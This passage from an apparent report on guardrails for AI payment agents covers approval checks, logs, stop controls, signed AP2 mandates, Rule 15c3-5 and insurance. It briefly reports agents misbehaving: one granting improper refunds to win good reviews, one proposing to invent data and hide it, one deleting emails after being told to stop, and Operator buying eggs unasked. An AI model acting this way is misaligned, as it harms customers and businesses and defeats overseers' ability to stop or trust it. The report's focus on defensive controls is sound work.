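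Even an attentive person can miss a problem because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the request. For example, emailing a file to a supplier looks routine unless the employee knows that the agent has just copied customers' addresses into it.

The payment system, not the agent, should enforce the approval step. That would have stopped Operator's egg purchase, because the check would not have depended on the agent asking for approval.

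### Logs and a stop control

Logs can shorten the time before someone notices a fault, although they don't prevent payments. An employee who compared 300 random refunds a month with the refund policy would expect to find about three mistakes. Finding nine or ten would suggest that something had changed. Such checks could have exposed the customer-service agent that reportedly started granting improper refunds to earn good reviews.

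The logs should come from the software around the model, because the model's own account may be unreliable. Hua and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI saw an agent in training write a task summary that proposed inventing missing historical data and hiding this from the user. They recommend recording each approval in a structured form that shows who gave it and exactly which action it covered, which helps if the two sides later disagree about what the user allowed. Detailed logs can contain customers' private information, so the retailer has to protect the logs.

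Once someone notices a fault, they need a reliable way to stop the agent. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. A proper stop control cuts off the agent's access to the payment company or database, so it works even if the model doesn't follow an instruction to stop. Cutting off access may leave some jobs half finished, and someone then has to work out which payments went through. The retailer also has to decide who can use the control overnight.

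Very fast systems need an automatic stop. Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute while its software ran and its staff looked for the cause. The loss would have been far smaller if trading had halted when the account exceeded its $2 million limit.

### Signed payment mandates

A shop can't enforce a customer's spending limit if it doesn't know the limit exists. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, digitally signed records of what an agent may buy. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing the protocol to an industry group that develops security standards.

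AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can make a purchase while the customer is away.

1. The agent drafts the limits for the purchase. A trusted screen, which must not be run by a language model, shows them to the customer for approval. The result is a signed "open" mandate.
2. The agent chooses the goods, and the shop signs a record of the items and price.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that specific purchase.
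4. The shop and the company supplying the payment details check the purchase against the customer's limits. They must use deterministic code, so a language model can't decide that a purchase is close enough.
5. Both sides of the transaction produce receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, including a maximum amount, a total budget, approved shops and a range of dates. In its main example, the agent may spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and it buys something for $199. A budget across several purchases requires someone to keep a running total.

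Under this system, the shopping agent whose customer wanted shoes for under $100 could not have bought a £250 pair. Fowler had asked Operator only to find cheap eggs, so it would have had no mandate to buy them. But a spending limit would not have helped the customer whose agent booked a hotel in the wrong Paris, because the price was normal. Her mandate would have had to specify the city.

Mandates can also contain mistakes. The same AP2 page defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50, which looks like dollars. Someone who enters a limit in the wrong unit could make it 100 times too high, the same error that caused the retailer's worst night.

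Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that banks and regulators need to know what the user authorised and whether the transaction stayed within it. AP2 can supply that evidence, but its specification leaves open how to resolve disputes.

### Rule 15c3-5

US stockbrokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through that access, must by law put hard limits on automated trading. This duty comes from Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

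The text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders whose price or size is outside appropriate limits, whether one at a time or over a short period
- reject orders that appear to be duplicates
- send immediate reports of completed trades to the staff who monitor them

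The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control. A customer's trading software therefore can't set its own limits, much as the retailer's spending limit should be outside the model. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify it. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it covers orders from AI agents as well as those from people.

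Knight Capital's $12 million penalty in 2013 was the first under this rule. Firms can also be fined for limits that are too loose. In a more recent case, Nasdaq Texas, a stock exchange, fined TD Securities over controls that were "not reasonably designed" to prevent erroneous orders between November 2021 and April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. One control had a threshold of 500 percent of a stock's average daily trading volume, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. The firm later cut the threshold to 30 percent and settled the charges.

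No similar rule covers a shop's refunds. A rule for every business with an agent would be excessive, because a bad order on an exchange can disrupt a whole market, while a bad refund mostly hurts the shop. But payment companies could offer hourly and per-payment limits as standard, which would protect small businesses without programmers.

### Reasonable care and insurance

Guardrails also affect how much a company can recover in court. An hourly ceiling would reduce the expected cost of the retailer's once-in-a-century night from $39,600 a year to at most $1,200, and setting one up would probably cost much less than it saved. If the retailer had no ceiling and sued its provider for negligence over the full $3.96 million, the provider could argue that the retailer had also been careless in not setting one, and in many places a court could reduce the damages.

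People harmed by an agent could use the same reasoning against its deployer. A company would have a decent defence if it had limited its agent's access, tested its stop control and kept good logs. Its defence would be weaker if it had relied on an employee to approve hundreds of requests a day, especially now that published research shows how many mistakes people let through. A written limit can also count against a company. If the company switched the limit off during a busy week, the claimant would have evidence that it knew about the risk.

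Limits matter even more directly to insurers. Under the pricing formula that Xu and colleagues use, covering the worst night would cost the retailer about $279,000 a year without a ceiling. With a ceiling that held the loss to at most $120,000, and the same chance of a loss, cover would cost about $8,500. An insurer could make the ceiling a condition of cover. A retailer that raised it for the Christmas rush without telling the insurer might then not be covered for a loss.

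### The cost to autonomy

An obvious objection to limits is that they remove the benefit of not having to watch the agent. Some evidence suggests that interruptions reduce output. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automated check submitted about 25 percent more code changes than others. Those who adopted it may have been enthusiastic users who were more productive anyway, so the check may account for only part of the difference.

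Gong (2026) replies in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent's value comes from how many actions people can safely delegate to it, not from how much freedom it has. On this view, limits make agents more useful, because a business that knows the most it can lose will let an agent do more. This is persuasive for the refund agent. Legitimate refunds almost never exceed the purchase price, so a rule against larger ones would cost the retailer very little.

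The objection is stronger for a general-purpose assistant with a web browser, because nobody can say in advance how much it should spend in an hour or which websites it will need. *Let the Agent Do It?* also finds that agents can stay within their permissions while going beyond the task. The user has to accept either frequent interruptions or limits loose enough to allow an expensive mistake. A $200 prepaid card would at least cap the assistant's spending, as long as nobody else could add money to the card.
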